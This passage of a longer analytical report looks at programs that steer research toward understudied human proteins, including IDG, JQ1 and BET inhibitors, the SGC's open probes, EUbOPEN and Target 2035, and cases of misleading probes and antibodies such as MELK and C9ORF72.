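The case for these families is weaker if the aim was to move scientists toward the unknown. Drug companies already employed many people who knew how to work on kinases and GPCRs, and some of them would probably have reached the neglected members eventually. The move was also relatively short, because someone who studies one kinase can study a closely related one with much the same equipment and training. That isn't true of a protein with no known relatives, so the program provides little evidence about whether tools and small grants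 would work for the rest of Tdark. The NIH Common Fund hoped that success in three families would make it easier to extend the approach to others. NIH has since reissued a similar call for small grants, *Pilot Projects Investigating Understudied Proteins Associated with Rare Diseases*, which bases the choice of proteins on their link to a disease. That seems a sensible change, since it gives scientists a reason to care about the protein from the start.

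The three families were a reasonable but cautious choice for a program about drug targets. Most of the proteins on the list were similar to ones biologists had already studied.

### Whether attention moved

*Far away from the lamppost* was a reply to the study by Stoeger and colleagues of why scientists neglect so many genes. Oprea, Jan and the other center leaders argued that IDG and similar programs were already correcting the problem, and objected that the study had left out their data. They acknowledged that the omission reflected a wider problem, since some programs produce resources faster than researchers can learn about them, and some had done so for over a decade. If specialists in neglected genes could overlook these resources, ordinary cell biologists easily could too. The comment gives no figures on whether scientists had changed what they study, and in 2018 it was probably too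 early to have any.

Sharma later showed the council a chart of publications on the program's three families from 2008 to 2022 and concluded that interest in the understudied families had increased. The chart rightly leaves out papers by IDG's own awardees. But it has no line for similar proteins outside the program, so it can't separate IDG's effect from the general growth of the literature.

No independent evaluation of IDG has come to light, nor any before-and-after count of papers on the listed proteins that uses a comparison group, though either may exist. According to the summary of NIH's *Illuminating the Druggable Genome Data Coordinating Center*, a grant to preserve the program's data, nobody was evaluating the pilot grants' results or storing them in one place, and the results might be lost.

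An evaluator would need to estimate how many papers would have been published on the listed proteins without IDG. Suppose that outside scientists published an average of four papers a year on each listed protein before the program and nine afterward, while the average for similar unlisted proteins rose from four to seven. The listed proteins gained five papers a year and the unlisted ones gained three, so the program's estimated effect would be two papers a year per protein. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it depends on finding unlisted proteins for which publication grew as much as it would have for the listed ones without the program.

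The best comparison for the listed proteins would be proteins in the same three families that narrowly missed the list, provided NIH's records show where the cut-off was. The two groups are alike in most respects. Well-known members of those families would be a poor comparison because NIH picked proteins with low scores, and some of those scores were probably only temporarily low and would have recovered anyway. Equally obscure proteins from other families avoid that problem but lack the interest of drug companies. The neglected nuclear receptors, which were in the pilot but later dropped, could serve as a small additional check.

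The evaluator would also need to use the original list, because NIH expected its priorities to change during the program, and a list updated later could favour proteins that had become popular. Pharos covers every human protein, so it may have raised interest in the unlisted ones too, which would make IDG look less effective than it was. And if scientists switched to the listed proteins from other neglected ones, the comparison would show a gain even though total work on neglected proteins had not changed.

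NIH could have made the program's effect much easier to measure by having the kinase center choose at random which of the equally promising kinases to work on first. The center could not make tools for 162 kinases at once, and after three years it had compounds for about 30. With a random order, the kinases still waiting would have been a fair comparison group at almost no extra cost.

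## JQ1: a freely shared molecule and the research field that followed

The small molecule JQ1 drew far more interest from drug developers than IDG's kinase tools have. It blocks four related human proteins, the best known of which is BRD4. Its makers published its structure in 2010 and mailed free samples to other laboratories, and a large field of research followed. Supporters of open reagents cite JQ1 as evidence that sharing a good probe can change what scientists study.

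### What counts as a chemical probe

Many molecules block a protein, but few do it cleanly enough to show what the protein does. The European partnership EUbOPEN lists its requirements for such molecules in *Chemical probes*, and each requirement rules out a different mistake.

| Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Acts on the purified target at 100 nM or less | Weak compounds, which work only at doses that affect many other proteins |
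| Is at least 30 times more potent against the target than against related proteins | Effects that come from a close relative of the target |
| Reaches the target in cells at 1 micromolar (1,000 nM) or less, or 10 micromolar for shallow sites where two proteins meet | Compounds that cannot enter cells or cannot compete with the target's natural partners |
| Does not poison cells below 10 micromolar, unless blocking the target is what harms them | General damage that looks like a specific effect |
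| Comes with a similar but inactive molecule, where feasible | Effects of the compound's structure that have nothing to do with the target |

*Chemogenomics for drug discovery* (Quinlan and Brennan, 2021) adds a check against a standard panel of unrelated proteins that matter in pharmacology. The check can reveal side effects that nobody would predict from the target's own family.

The dose matters because a selective probe still binds related proteins at high enough concentrations. In the simplest model of binding, the share of a protein that has the compound attached is *C* / (*C* + *K*d), where *C* is the compound's concentration and *K*d, the dissociation constant, is the concentration at which half the protein is occupied. Suppose a probe has a *K*d of 50 nM for its target and 1,500 nM for a related protein, which just meets the 30-fold requirement. At 500 nM, it occupies 91 percent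 of the target and 25 percent of the related protein. At 5,000 nM, it occupies 99 percent of the target but also 77 percent of the related protein, and the experiment no longer shows which protein caused the effect.

### Bromodomains and BRD4

DNA winds around proteins called histones. Cells attach small chemical tags called acetyl groups to histones, mostly near genes in use. A bromodomain is a section of a protein with a pocket that fits an acetylated histone, so it holds the protein at those genes. *Selective inhibition of BET bromodomains* (Filippakopoulos, Qi et al., 2010), the paper that introduced JQ1, reports 57 bromodomains in 41 human proteins. Four of these proteins, BRD2, BRD3, BRD4 and BRDT, make up the BET family. BRD4 recruits other proteins that help the cell transcribe a gene, the first step in making the protein the gene encodes.

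By 2010, scientists knew enough about BRD4 to have a reason to want an inhibitor. They had known for several years that the protein helps cause NUT midline carcinoma, a rare and deadly cancer in which a rearranged chromosome fuses the BRD4 gene to the NUT gene. When researchers silenced the fused gene, the cancer cells matured and stopped dividing. But they lacked a good inhibitor, and according to *Functional Roles of Bromodomain Proteins in Cancer*, the field expected any bromodomain inhibitor to block all the bromodomains at once.

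### How the 2010 paper tested JQ1

The Japanese company Mitsubishi had patented compounds that bound BRD4 and seem to have come from its research on inflammation. James Bradner's laboratory at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston used these compounds and a crystal structure of BRD4 to design JQ1, and worked with the SGC to test it.

Filippakopoulos and colleagues measured binding in several ways:

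1. They heated 37 purified bromodomains with and without JQ1. A protein that has a molecule bound to it usually unfolds at a higher temperature. The BET bromodomains unfolded at temperatures about 4 to 10 °C higher with JQ1, and no others shifted significantly.
2. They measured the heat that binding released, which gave a *K*d of about 50 nM for BRD4's first bromodomain and 90 nM for its second.
3. They checked that JQ1 pushes an acetylated piece of histone out of the pocket. Half of the effect occurred at 77 nM for the first bromodomain and 33 nM for the second, but took more than 10,000 nM for CREBBP, a bromodomain protein outside the BET family.
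4. They attached a fluorescent label to BRD4 in living cells, bleached a small spot with a laser and timed how quickly the glow returned. It returned much faster with 500 nM of JQ1, which suggests that BRD4 had come loose from the DNA and was moving freely.

JQ1 exists in two mirror-image forms. Only one fits the pocket, so the other served as an inactive control. The active form made NUT midline carcinoma cells flatten, mature and stop dividing, much as silencing the fused gene had done, while the control had little effect. In mice carrying tumours from patients, 18 days of treatment shrank the tumours and prolonged survival.

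JQ1 is selective for the BET family but not for BRD4 within it. The Structural Genomics Consortium's data page gives a *K*d of 49 nM for BRD4's first bromodomain, 60 nM for BRD3's, 128 nM for BRD2's and 190 nM for BRDT's. The largest gap is about fourfold, far below 30-fold. Scientists therefore need another method, such as silencing one gene at a time, to attribute an effect of JQ1 to BRD4. The consortium also tested JQ1 on 55 unrelated receptors and ion channels and found notable activity at only two. However, *A bromodomain-independent mechanism of gene regulation by the BET inhibitor JQ1* later reported that the molecule also directly activates PXR, a nuclear receptor.

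### Free samples and the link to MYC

In a public talk transcribed by the subtitling site Amara, Bradner explained why he shared JQ1. He said a drug company would probably have kept the molecule secret until it had turned the prototype into a drug. His group published the structure and the recipe at the prototype stage and offered free samples to anyone who wrote in. His laboratory was small, and he expected others to learn things about the molecule that his group would not have found alone. He called the decision a "social experiment" in being as open as possible at the earliest stage of drug discovery.

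Between the previous December and the talk, the group sent JQ1 to 40 laboratories in the United States and 30 in Europe, many of them owned by drug companies. Bradner said recipients had found that JQ1 turned leukaemia cells into normal white blood cells, that mice with multiple myeloma (a cancer of the bone marrow) responded dramatically, and that treated mice on a high-fat diet did not develop fatty livers. The group kept a commercial interest in JQ1 through a start-up, Tensha Therapeutics, which was about to take over the work of turning it into a medicine.

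JQ1 interested cancer researchers in general because of MYC, a gene that drives growth in many tumours. Bradner named the MYC protein as one of three major causes of cancer that no drug could target. BRD4 offered an indirect way to target it. *miR-3140 suppresses tumor cell growth by targeting BRD4 via its coding sequence* describes how BRD4 gathers at the stretches of DNA that control MYC and increases its transcription. Blocking BRD4 reduces the supply of MYC, and *Inhibition of BET bromodomains as a therapeutic strategy for cancer drug discovery* reports that this suppresses the growth of leukaemia cells. Quinlan and Brennan cite further studies in which JQ1 slowed lymphoma and cancers of the breast, colon and brain.

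### The comparison with closed compounds

In *Open Access Could Transform Drug Discovery* (2016), Arshad, Smith and colleagues tried to measure what openness had contributed by comparing JQ1 with similar compounds that their developers had not released openly. They used Web of Science, an index of academic papers, to count the researchers who had taken up each compound and identify their disciplines, and a patent database to trace later inventions. More researchers had taken up JQ1, they came from a wider range of disciplines, and more patents had followed. Arshad and colleagues concluded that openness had encouraged innovation and that the patents countered the fear that it would reduce commercial value. Several of them, including the first author, worked at the SGC, which had helped develop JQ1 and promotes open sharing.

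The result fits Bradner's account, but it comes from comparing one open compound with a few closed ones, and JQ1 differed from those in ways other than access. It was one of the first two BET inhibitors described in detail, it had a thoroughly tested control, and Bradner promoted it energetically.

The other early inhibitor was GlaxoSmithKline's I-BET762, which came out within months of JQ1. GlaxoSmithKline found its starting compound by screening for molecules that switch on a gene involved in cholesterol transport, and learned only later that the compound acts on BET proteins. I-BET762 is structurally very similar to JQ1. If Bradner had kept JQ1 secret, scientists would still have learned in 2010 that a small molecule could block BET proteins selectively. *Functional Roles of Bromodomain Proteins in Cancer* credits both compounds with overturning the old pessimism and stimulating interest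 in bromodomains. Some of JQ1's influence therefore came from published knowledge rather than free samples.

The availability of I-BET762, another BET inhibitor, also makes counts of JQ1 papers hard to interpret. A biologist who used JQ1 because it was free might otherwise have bought or synthesised a different BET inhibitor and done the same experiment. That paper would raise the JQ1 count without adding to the research on BRD4. Patent counts have a similar problem, because a company that patents a slightly altered JQ1 may just be working around competitors' patents.

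The link to MYC is another rival explanation, because a protein that controls a famous cancer gene would attract researchers whatever the terms of access. But scientists confirmed and extended that link largely with BET inhibitors, so the probes deserve some credit for the interest that followed. As with the nuclear receptors that Isserlin and colleagues studied, researchers had a reason to study the protein before the probe existed, so JQ1 can't show what a tool would do for a protein with no known link to disease.

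The choice of case is the hardest problem to correct. JQ1 was already a celebrated success by 2016, and a study that starts from a success will tend to find that whatever preceded it worked. In Novartis' *Open science demystified*, an interviewer asked whether other shared compounds were likely to be as interesting as JQ1. The interviewee answered "Yes, definitely", because many important medicines turn out to have uses their inventors did not plan. That is a good reason to share compounds, but it doesn't show how often sharing one creates a research field.

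Other cases have been less successful. The SGC and Pfizer released PFI-1, a BET probe with a different structure, but BET research was already under way, so we can learn little from PFI-1 about whether a probe can start a field. The kinases on IDG's list are a better comparison, since drug developers have done little with them despite the new probes. Some of those probes are recent, though, and their users may need more time.

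A fairer study would start with all of the SGC's probes, including the obscure ones, and count papers on the target protein rather than on the compound. Bromodomains would be a good place to begin because chemists made probes for different members of the family in different years. CBP-30, for example, targets the proteins CBP and p300. An evaluator could plot yearly papers for all 41 proteins and check whether the count for each one rose after its own probe appeared, compared with proteins that didn't have one yet. If the counts all rose together after 2010, the news that bromodomains were druggable probably mattered more than the individual probes.

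### The clinical record

JQ1 itself was unsuitable as a medicine because the body clears it so quickly that, as Quinlan and Brennan explain, an effective dose would be more than patients could tolerate. Companies developed related compounds that last longer in the body, but most have had disappointing results. I-BET762 entered trials in 2012 and helped some patients, but only briefly. Merck ended work on OTX015, which is almost identical to JQ1, after it caused serious side effects and did too little against tumours. AbbVie's mivebresib, which has a different structure, stabilised the disease in a modest share of patients but had little other benefit.

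*Epigenetic drugs in cancer therapy*, a review from December 2025, reports that the early BET inhibitors have seldom shrunk tumours other than NUT carcinoma, the cancer with the clearest genetic link to BRD4. The drugs also lower the number of platelets, the blood cells that stop bleeding, which limits the dose. A chemical probe need not be safe in people. Filippakopoulos and colleagues had seen no overt toxicity in the mouse experiments with JQ1, so there was little warning of the problem.

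The most advanced candidate is pelabresib, formerly CPI-0610, whose design at Constellation Pharmaceuticals was directly inspired by JQ1. It is being developed for myelofibrosis, a blood cancer that scars the bone marrow and enlarges the spleen. In the MANIFEST-2 trial, 430 patients took the standard drug, ruxolitinib, with either pelabresib or a placebo. The week 24 figures below come from HealthDay's *Pelabresib Plus Ruxolitinib Improves Underlying Myelofibrosis* (2025), the week 96 spleen figures from Oncology Pipeline's *Novartis perseveres with pelabresib*, and the data on progression to leukaemia from OncLive (2025).

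| Outcome | With pelabresib | With placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Spleen at least 35% smaller at week 24 | 65.9% | 35.2% |
| Symptom score at least halved at week 24 | 52.3% | 46.3% |
| Spleen at least 35% smaller at week 96 | 45% | 30% |
| Progression to leukaemia in longer follow-up | 5.1% | 3.7% |

The effect on the spleen is large, but patients probably care more about symptoms, where the difference was not statistically significant. The biggest problem has been leukaemia. According to Fierce Biotech's *Novartis' $2.9B MorphoSys bet stumbles as safety signal delays filing by years*, Novartis bought pelabresib's owner in 2024, saw more cases of leukaemia among patients on the drug, postponed its application for approval and wrote off $800 million. The gap has since narrowed to roughly 11 cases against 8, based on the latest percentages and about 215 patients in each group, and could easily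 be chance. Novartis now expects to need another large trial for the United States, China and Japan, though it thinks the 96-week results will support an application in the European Union.

*Acetylation in ovarian cancer*, a review from July 2026, states that no regulator has yet approved a BET inhibitor. In November, Novartis (2026) still described the BET inhibitor pelabresib as investigational and planned to present its 144-week results at a conference in December. The sixteen years since the JQ1 paper fall within the 12 to 20 years that Oprea and colleagues estimated a dark protein takes to become a drug target. But BRD4 already had a known function and a link to cancer, and dozens of laboratories were soon working on it.

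## From single probes to every human protein: the Structural Genomics Consortium, EUbOPEN and Target 2035

The SGC, which tested JQ1 with Bradner's laboratory, now leads a campaign to make a research tool for nearly every human protein. The SGC's members include drug companies, which help choose the proteins and agree not to patent the results.

### Who pays and what they get

GlaxoSmithKline, the Wellcome Trust (a British medical charity) and Canadian funders set up the consortium, according to Donner's *A conversation with Aled Edwards*. Public money has remained important. In 2017, Canada's science minister announced a $33 million investment in the fourth phase of the Canadian work, according to Ontario Genomics' *Structural Genomics Consortium*. UIDP's *Open Science in Cross-Sector Partnerships* (2023) links more than $400 million of early-stage research to the consortium over 20 years,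 about four times what NIH spent on IDG in ten years.

Nine drug companies, including Bayer, Pfizer and Takeda, were members of SGC in its 2020–2025 phase. According to SGC's *FAQ for Non-Scientists*, a donation of 5 million euros lets an organisation nominate proteins for the consortium to work on. The donor doesn't own the results. Under its open science policy, SGC releases tools and data as quickly as it can and doesn't seek patents on them. In slides from 2010, SGC said its open work stops after the probe and the first experiments with it. Companies then do their own screening, improve the compounds and run clinical trials.

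Lee (2015) explains the consortium's reasoning from the inside in *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way*. Patents on half-developed discoveries can stop others from using them, and most universities lose money on their licensing offices anyway. Contracts are also expensive. Lee estimates that a company typically budgets hundreds of thousands of dollars to fund and manage a single collaboration, whereas the consortium had sent out over 4,000 probe samples with almost no transaction costs. He suggests that its open network is therefore worth hundreds of millions of dollars. That seems too high, since few of those who asked for a free sample would have paid for a full collaboration.

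A company could let others pay and use the results for free, but SGC advertises that members get a say in the consortium's direction and joint work on their own priority projects. Members also share the cost of finding out which proteins are not worth pursuing. Ackloo, Antolin and colleagues (2023), in *Target 2035 – an update on private sector contributions*, asked companies why they take part. Janssen said that sharing probes between companies helps it decide sooner whether to pursue a protein. Merck KGaA worried that biologists who use poor compounds draw the wrong conclusion about a protein and prompt companies to start drug programs that will never help a patient.

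### Whether companies steer the work

A company that pays to nominate proteins will presumably choose ones it might want to target with drugs. But it has little reason to share work on a protein it is already confident about, so its nominations may well be neglected proteins too. RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium* reports that many investors saw the consortium as a way to "de-risk" new areas of science.

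The work that led to JQ1 fits this account. More than 400 proteins help control gene activity epigenetically, through chemical marks on DNA and histones and the proteins that read them. In 2010 only one family of these, with more than 20 members, had published inhibitors that worked in cells. Lee says that GlaxoSmithKline proposed making open probes for the others in 2009, and that advice from GlaxoSmithKline scientists led the consortium to BRD4. The company registered the first clinical trial of a BET inhibitor in April 2012, but it had found its compound independently. Small companies registered nearly all the later trials, so GlaxoSmithKline's membership in the consortium did not give it exclusive use of the idea.

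The probes companies donate follow commercial interest more closely. Bayer told Ackloo and colleagues that it had contributed 28 probes, most of which came from its own attempts to develop drugs. One was a former clinical candidate. The donated probes are good compounds and cost the consortium little, but they cover proteins that company chemists were already interested in. Companies are more adventurous when they develop probes jointly with the consortium. Bayer's joint probes include the first potent and selective probe for the protein USP21, and Merck KGaA's include one for three understudied kinases.

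Company nominations therefore probably favour neglected proteins that look like potential drug targets. A protein with no known relatives and no link to disease would have few sponsors. Charities and governments could correct for this with their own nominations. Comparing who nominated each protein with the proteins' Target Development Levels would show whether they do.

Choosing neglected proteins doesn't guarantee that anyone will study them. Lee concedes that scientists have focused disproportionately on the consortium's earliest tools and explored the later ones less. He attributes this to risk aversion.

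### The tally and an outside evaluation

As of June 2026, SGC listed more than 4,000 structures, more than 200 probes developed with partners, and more than 140 donated probes. *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships* gives the 2013 totals as 1,195 structures and 17 probes and other compounds, so the consortium's production of probes has clearly accelerated.

The 2013 figures come from the RAND Europe evaluation, which the consortium commissioned and RAND carried out with Canada's Institute on Governance. RAND found the consortium's research reliable and efficient, and most interviewees welcomed open access. But many interviewees were funders or partners who had already chosen to take part.

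The evaluators struggled to put a value on the results. They cited $15 million of financing for Tensha, the start-up based on JQ1, and another spin-out's own estimate that helping scientists choose effective antibodies might save $1 billion. They said a key limitation was the difficulty of attributing discoveries to the consortium. None of these measures shows whether outside scientists moved to neglected proteins, and no later independent evaluation appears to address that question.

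### EUbOPEN

EUbOPEN was a five-year European partnership of 22 academic and industrial organisations. It began in 2020 and, according to ChEMBL, finished in October 2025. Tredup, Ackloo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward target 2035*, describe four lines of work:

- Assembling a library of chemogenomic compounds, which each hit a few known proteins.
- Making new chemical probes, and finding faster ways to turn a weak binder into a potent one.
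- Testing the compounds on cells and tissue from patients with inflammatory bowel disease, colorectal cancer, liver fibrosis or multiple sclerosis.
- Storing and distributing the compounds and data.

The partners focused their new probes on two difficult groups of proteins: solute carriers, which move nutrients and other molecules across cell membranes, and E3 ligases, which mark other proteins for destruction. They planned to make 50 new probes and collect 50 donated ones. In November 2024 Tredup and colleagues reported that the project was on track to reach 100 by May 2025 and had already sent out more than 6,000 samples of probes and their inactive controls. A later total from ChEMBL, which is run by one of the partners, was "something like 200 probes". The two totals may include different things, and 100 is the safer figure.

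The library covers about a third of all druggable proteins. By the high estimate that NIH cites, 4,000 proteins are druggable, so the library would cover about 1,300, or 6 to 7 percent of all human proteins. The partners mostly selected compounds that chemists had already made. When the project began, public databases held 566,735 compounds with recorded activity against 2,899 human proteins, and kinase inhibitors and GPCR ligands dominated the collection. The library therefore makes existing chemistry much more useful, but it can't cover proteins for which nobody has made a compound.

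The partners retested the compounds, which was valuable in itself. About 30 percent of the candidates for the kinase set failed, mostly because they were less potent or less selective than the published data had suggested.

### How overlapping targets identify a protein

One compound that hits several proteins can't show which of them matters, but a set of such compounds can if their targets overlap in the right way. Here is an invented example with three compounds and four proteins.

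| Compound | Protein A | Protein B | Protein C | Protein D | Effect on diseased cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocks | Blocks | No action | No action | Stops growth |
| 2 | No action | Blocks | Blocks | No action | Stops growth |
| 3 | No action | No action | Blocks | Blocks | None |

Compound 3 blocks C and D and has no effect, so blocking either of those proteins doesn't stop growth. Compound 2 stops growth, and it blocks only B and C. With C ruled out, B must be responsible. That also explains why compound 1 works, although A might contribute. Testing a compound that blocks only A would show whether it does.

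If only one protein is responsible for an effect, *n* compounds can distinguish at most 2*ⁿ* − 1 proteins, because each protein must be hit by at least one compound and by a different combination of compounds from every other protein. Three compounds could therefore distinguish up to seven proteins, and ten could distinguish up to 1,023.

Real experiments need far more compounds. Compounds 1 and 2 might both hit a fifth protein that nobody tested, or compound 3 might have failed to enter the cells. Growth might also stop only when two proteins are blocked together. EUbOPEN guards against some of these errors by including up to five compounds for each protein, with different chemical structures so that they are unlikely to share unknown targets. Tredup and colleagues regard the sets as an interim solution until chemists find more selective molecules.

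### The goal of Target 2035 and its first phase

EUbOPEN was one contribution to Target 2035, which public funders and scientists from universities and industry conceived in 2018. Its stated goal varies between documents. Müller and colleagues wanted tools for nearly all human proteins by 2035, and counted chemogenomic compounds and functional antibodies as well as probes. In 2026 SGC wrote of "every human protein" in one announcement and "most human proteins" in its brochure, a difference that could be thousands of proteins.

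The first phase ran from 2020 to 2025. Its organisers set out to collect existing compounds, make new probes for druggable proteins, build shared databases and create facilities for proteins that seemed undruggable. A pilot project in Toronto compared ways of getting from a gene to a compound, using the WDR proteins, a large and little-explored family. The work was mostly preparation, and SGC calls these years "stealth mode", though they included free public webinars.

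In 2025 the organisers published their plan for the second phase, written by 78 authors from 30 organisations. It concentrates on finding hits, which are molecules that bind a protein and can serve as the starting point for a probe. The cost and time needed to develop a probe had hardly changed in a decade, which the organisers blamed on this step. They want computers to do most of the hit-finding, but the computers first need data to learn from.

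### The data loop

SGC's *Transforming Hit-Finding into a Computational Endeavor* (2025) describes a cycle of experiments and predictions:

1. Laboratories around the world purify more than 2,000 different human proteins and check their quality. Outside scientists can send in a protein they have purified. They receive any confirmed hits and may pursue them, but must let the consortium share the data.
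2. The partners screen each protein against a very large collection of molecules, using one of the two methods described below.
3. They run further tests on the apparent hits to confirm that they bind and measure how tightly.
4. They release the results on an open platform called AIRCHECK, including the molecules that did not bind.
5. Computer scientists use the data to train machine-learning models that predict which other molecules will bind. Many of them belong to MAINFRAME, a free international network that the SGC set up for this purpose.
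6. Laboratories test the predictions, and the results go back into the training data.

Both screening methods mix a protein with a huge number of molecules at once and wash away those that don't stick. In a DNA-encoded library, every molecule carries a DNA tag, and a machine reads the tags to identify the molecules that remain. Billions of molecules fit in one small tube. For comparison, drug companies' conventional collections typically hold 0.5 to 4 million compounds, according to *Barcode-free hit discovery from massive libraries*. In affinity-selection mass spectrometry, the molecules have no tags, and a mass spectrometer identifies the ones that remain.

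Neither method requires knowing what the protein does, so both suit neglected proteins well. But a molecule can bind a protein without changing its activity. *A data science roadmap for open science organizations* adds that DNA-encoded libraries produce many false positives and false negatives, and that chemists have to remake each hit without its tag to confirm it. ChEMBL notes that the partners in the new program will use the same library for every protein, so they can spot a molecule that seems to bind everything.

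The negative results matter because a model trained only on successful binders can't learn what distinguishes them from other molecules. Chemists seldom publish their failures, so the program may produce data that can't be found in the literature. Participants also give up intellectual property claims on the molecules they find.

CACHE, a public competition that the SGC helped found, tests whether the models work on proteins they have not seen. Each participant predicts up to 100 molecules that should bind a chosen protein. The organisers buy the molecules, test them and return the results, and participants who found real binders get a second round. This is a stricter test than asking a model to reproduce known results, because nobody knows the answers in advance. The first three challenges had 25 participants each. Two of them used coronavirus proteins, so those two provided little evidence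 about how well the models work on neglected human proteins.

### Progress to late 2026

The largest project in the second phase, LIGAND-AI, started in January 2026 with money from the Innovative Health Initiative, a European public–private fund. According to EMBL's *Powering drug discovery through AI-ready protein–ligand data*, the partners expect to study thousands of proteins and generate billions of data records.

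MAINFRAME had more than 250 members in over 45 countries when it held its first symposium in March. SGC's *Insights and Lessons Learned* (2026) reports that, in results presented there, how well the models performed in CACHE and a similar contest, DREAM, depended heavily on the protein, and difficult or understudied proteins were a particular problem. Older computational methods were still competitive. The participants agreed that the main obstacle was a lack of good data. That supports the plan to collect more data, but it also means that computers can't yet do what Target 2035 requires.

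SGC's *Every protein, together* (2026) reports that more than 170 people attended the first Target 2035 symposium in Toronto in September. Interest among specialists is evidently growing. The number of proteins screened, out of the planned 2,000, would measure progress better, but no public count seems to be available.

### The distance to 20,000 proteins

The SGC's own probes and the donated ones total a little over 340. Even if each acts on a different protein, they cover less than 2 percent of the roughly 20,000 human proteins. The total has grown by about 25 a year since 2013. To reach every protein by the end of 2035, the campaign would need around 2,000 new probes a year, 80 times that rate. Covering only 4,000 druggable proteins would take almost 400 a year.

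The organisers don't expect to reach the goal at the old pace. Edwards and Owen (2025), in *Protein-ligand data at scale to support machine learning*, promise confirmed hits for thousands of proteins by 2030, along with algorithms that can predict hits for proteins without any experimental data. They call finding hits a key bottleneck, which may be true for a protein nobody has worked on, but a hit is still far from meeting the criteria for a probe. Tredup and colleagues, who include both Edwards and Owen, say that selectivity is especially costly and sometimes impossible to achieve. They also say that current timelines rule out a probe for every druggable protein in the near future.

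If the second phase succeeds, the most likely result by 2035 is therefore many hits and far fewer probes. A hit could still show that a neglected protein can bind a small molecule, which might persuade a company or a grant panel that the protein is worth more work.

### Proteins with no obvious binding site

A more basic objection is that many proteins may have nowhere for a small molecule to bind. Enzymes and receptors usually have a pocket that fits their natural partner, and a drug can occupy it. Other proteins work through broad, flat surfaces or have no fixed shape. If only about 4,000 human proteins are druggable, no model, however good, could find a small molecule for each of the other 16,000.

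The program's scientists have several replies. Müller and colleagues allow antibodies to count, which helps with proteins on the cell surface. But most antibodies can't enter a living cell unaided, so they are less useful for blocking the many proteins inside it. Tredup and colleagues point to newer kinds of molecule, such as PROTACs. One end of a PROTAC binds the target and the other binds an E3 ligase, which then marks the target for destruction. The first end needn't block the target's working part, so it can bind anywhere on the target, but it still needs a suitable site. Chemists have also made good use of only a few E3 ligases so far.

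Chemists have also overestimated how many proteins are undruggable. They once doubted that they could block bromodomains selectively. EUbOPEN's partners have since made a probe for SOCS2, part of an E3 ligase, at a site that chemists considered hard to drug. The site normally binds a phosphate group, and molecules that carry one have trouble getting into cells. The team designed a molecule that bonds permanently to the site and masked its phosphate with a chemical group to help it enter cells. This took careful work on a single protein, the kind of effort that Target 2035 hopes to avoid.

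Nobody knows how many proteins lack a usable site. Ackloo and colleagues used a computer estimate based on protein structures, including some predicted by AlphaFold, but a pocket that looks suitable on a computer may not bind anything. The second phase should give a better estimate, because the partners will test the same library on 2,000 varied proteins and publish the failures. A protein with no hits might still bind a molecule the library doesn't contain, though. The sample will also leave out proteins that are too difficult to purify, such as many of those embedded in cell membranes, so the share with hits won't apply directly to the other 18,000.

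## Misleading chemical probes and antibodies

A faulty chemical probe or antibody can still attract scientists to a neglected protein, and they may then spend years studying a function or disease link that the protein doesn't have. If a compound also blocks other proteins at the dose used, scientists may wrongly credit the effect to its intended target. Antibodies can mislead by binding a different protein, or many proteins at once, so that scientists mistake those proteins for the one they meant to measure.

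Scientists can catch both errors by disabling the gene for the protein and repeating the experiment. If the compound still has its effect, or the antibody still gives its signal, something other than the protein must be responsible. The gene-editing method CRISPR has made this test routine, but most laboratories could not easily do it in human cells when the two mistakes described below began.

### MELK, a cancer target that cancer cells don't need

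Biologists first described the kinase MELK in the late 1990s, in mouse embryos. *Challenges in validating candidate therapeutic targets in cancer* (2018) traces the later research. In 2005 a group reported that many human tumours have high levels of MELK's RNA, the message from which cells make the protein. Cancer cells also grew more slowly when the group used RNA interference to destroy that message. Another 32 articles then named MELK as a possible target for cancer drugs.

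The best-known MELK inhibitor, OTSSP167 (also called OTS167), halves the kinase's activity at 0.41 nM. That is far more potent than a chemical probe needs to be, but potency against one target doesn't show what else a compound hits. OTSSP167 slowed the growth of breast, lung, prostate and pancreatic tumours in mice, and according to *MELK—a conserved kinase*, the first trial in patients began in August 2013.

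Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2017), in *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*, disabled the MELK gene in breast cancer cells and in cells from six other types of cancer. The cells grew as fast as before, and the MELK inhibitor OTS167 (also called OTSSP167) still stopped them from dividing, although its supposed target was gone. Another group had become suspicious because a more selective inhibitor, HTH-01-091, affected breast cancer cells very differently from OTS167. In *MELK is not necessary for the proliferation of basal-like breast cancer cells*, that group removed or silenced MELK in several ways and also found that the cells did not need it to proliferate, at least in ordinary laboratory conditions.

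The original case looked strong because three kinds of evidence agreed. But RNA interference can silence unintended genes, much as a compound can block unintended proteins. And *MELK expression correlates with tumor mitotic activity but is not required* reports that MELK levels follow how actively a tumour's cells are dividing, so a fast-growing tumour will have high levels whether or not it needs MELK.

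Researchers have only partly adopted the correction. *Maternal Embryonic Leucine Zipper Kinase (MELK) in Cancer*, a review from January 2026, still describes OTSSP167 as a drug that "specifically targets" MELK, then mentions evidence that it works on tumour cells without MELK. *The role of MELK in cancer*, from September 2026, calls it a first-in-class MELK inhibitor and reports that one trial ended in 2021 because too few patients joined. The drug might still help some patients by acting on other proteins, but doctors who chose patients by their MELK levels would probably choose the wrong ones.

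A funder that judged success by attention would have been pleased with MELK. In little more than a decade, the kinase went from obscurity to having 33 papers, inhibitors from several companies, and clinical trials.

Research on another kinase, ERK5, had a similar problem. According to *ERK5 and Cell Proliferation*, the first ERK5 inhibitor, XMD8-92, blocks JQ1's target BRD4 about as strongly as it blocks ERK5. *ERK5 Signalling and Resistance to ERK1/2 Pathway Therapeutics* therefore concludes that nobody can tell whether a seemingly influential result on colorectal cancer was due to ERK5, BRD4 or both.

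### C9ORF72 and an antibody that could not detect it

A mutation in the gene C9ORF72 is the most common known genetic cause of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that gradually paralyses people, and of frontotemporal dementia. After geneticists identified the mutation in 2011, biologists needed an antibody to find out what the gene's protein does and where in the cell it does it. *Dystrophic neurites express C9orf72 in Alzheimer's disease brains* (2012) compared two antibodies and concluded that both reacted well with the protein. One of them also bound a protein common in the brain's support cells, so the other, sc-138763, looked like the safer choice.

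Laflamme, McKeever and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of an antibody characterization procedure*, checked the whole market. They found more than 100 catalogue entries for C9ORF72 antibodies, but companies often sell the same antibody under different names, and only 14 were distinct. The group added two from a British research unit, made human cells without the C9ORF72 gene, and tested all 16 antibodies in the three most common ways of using them:

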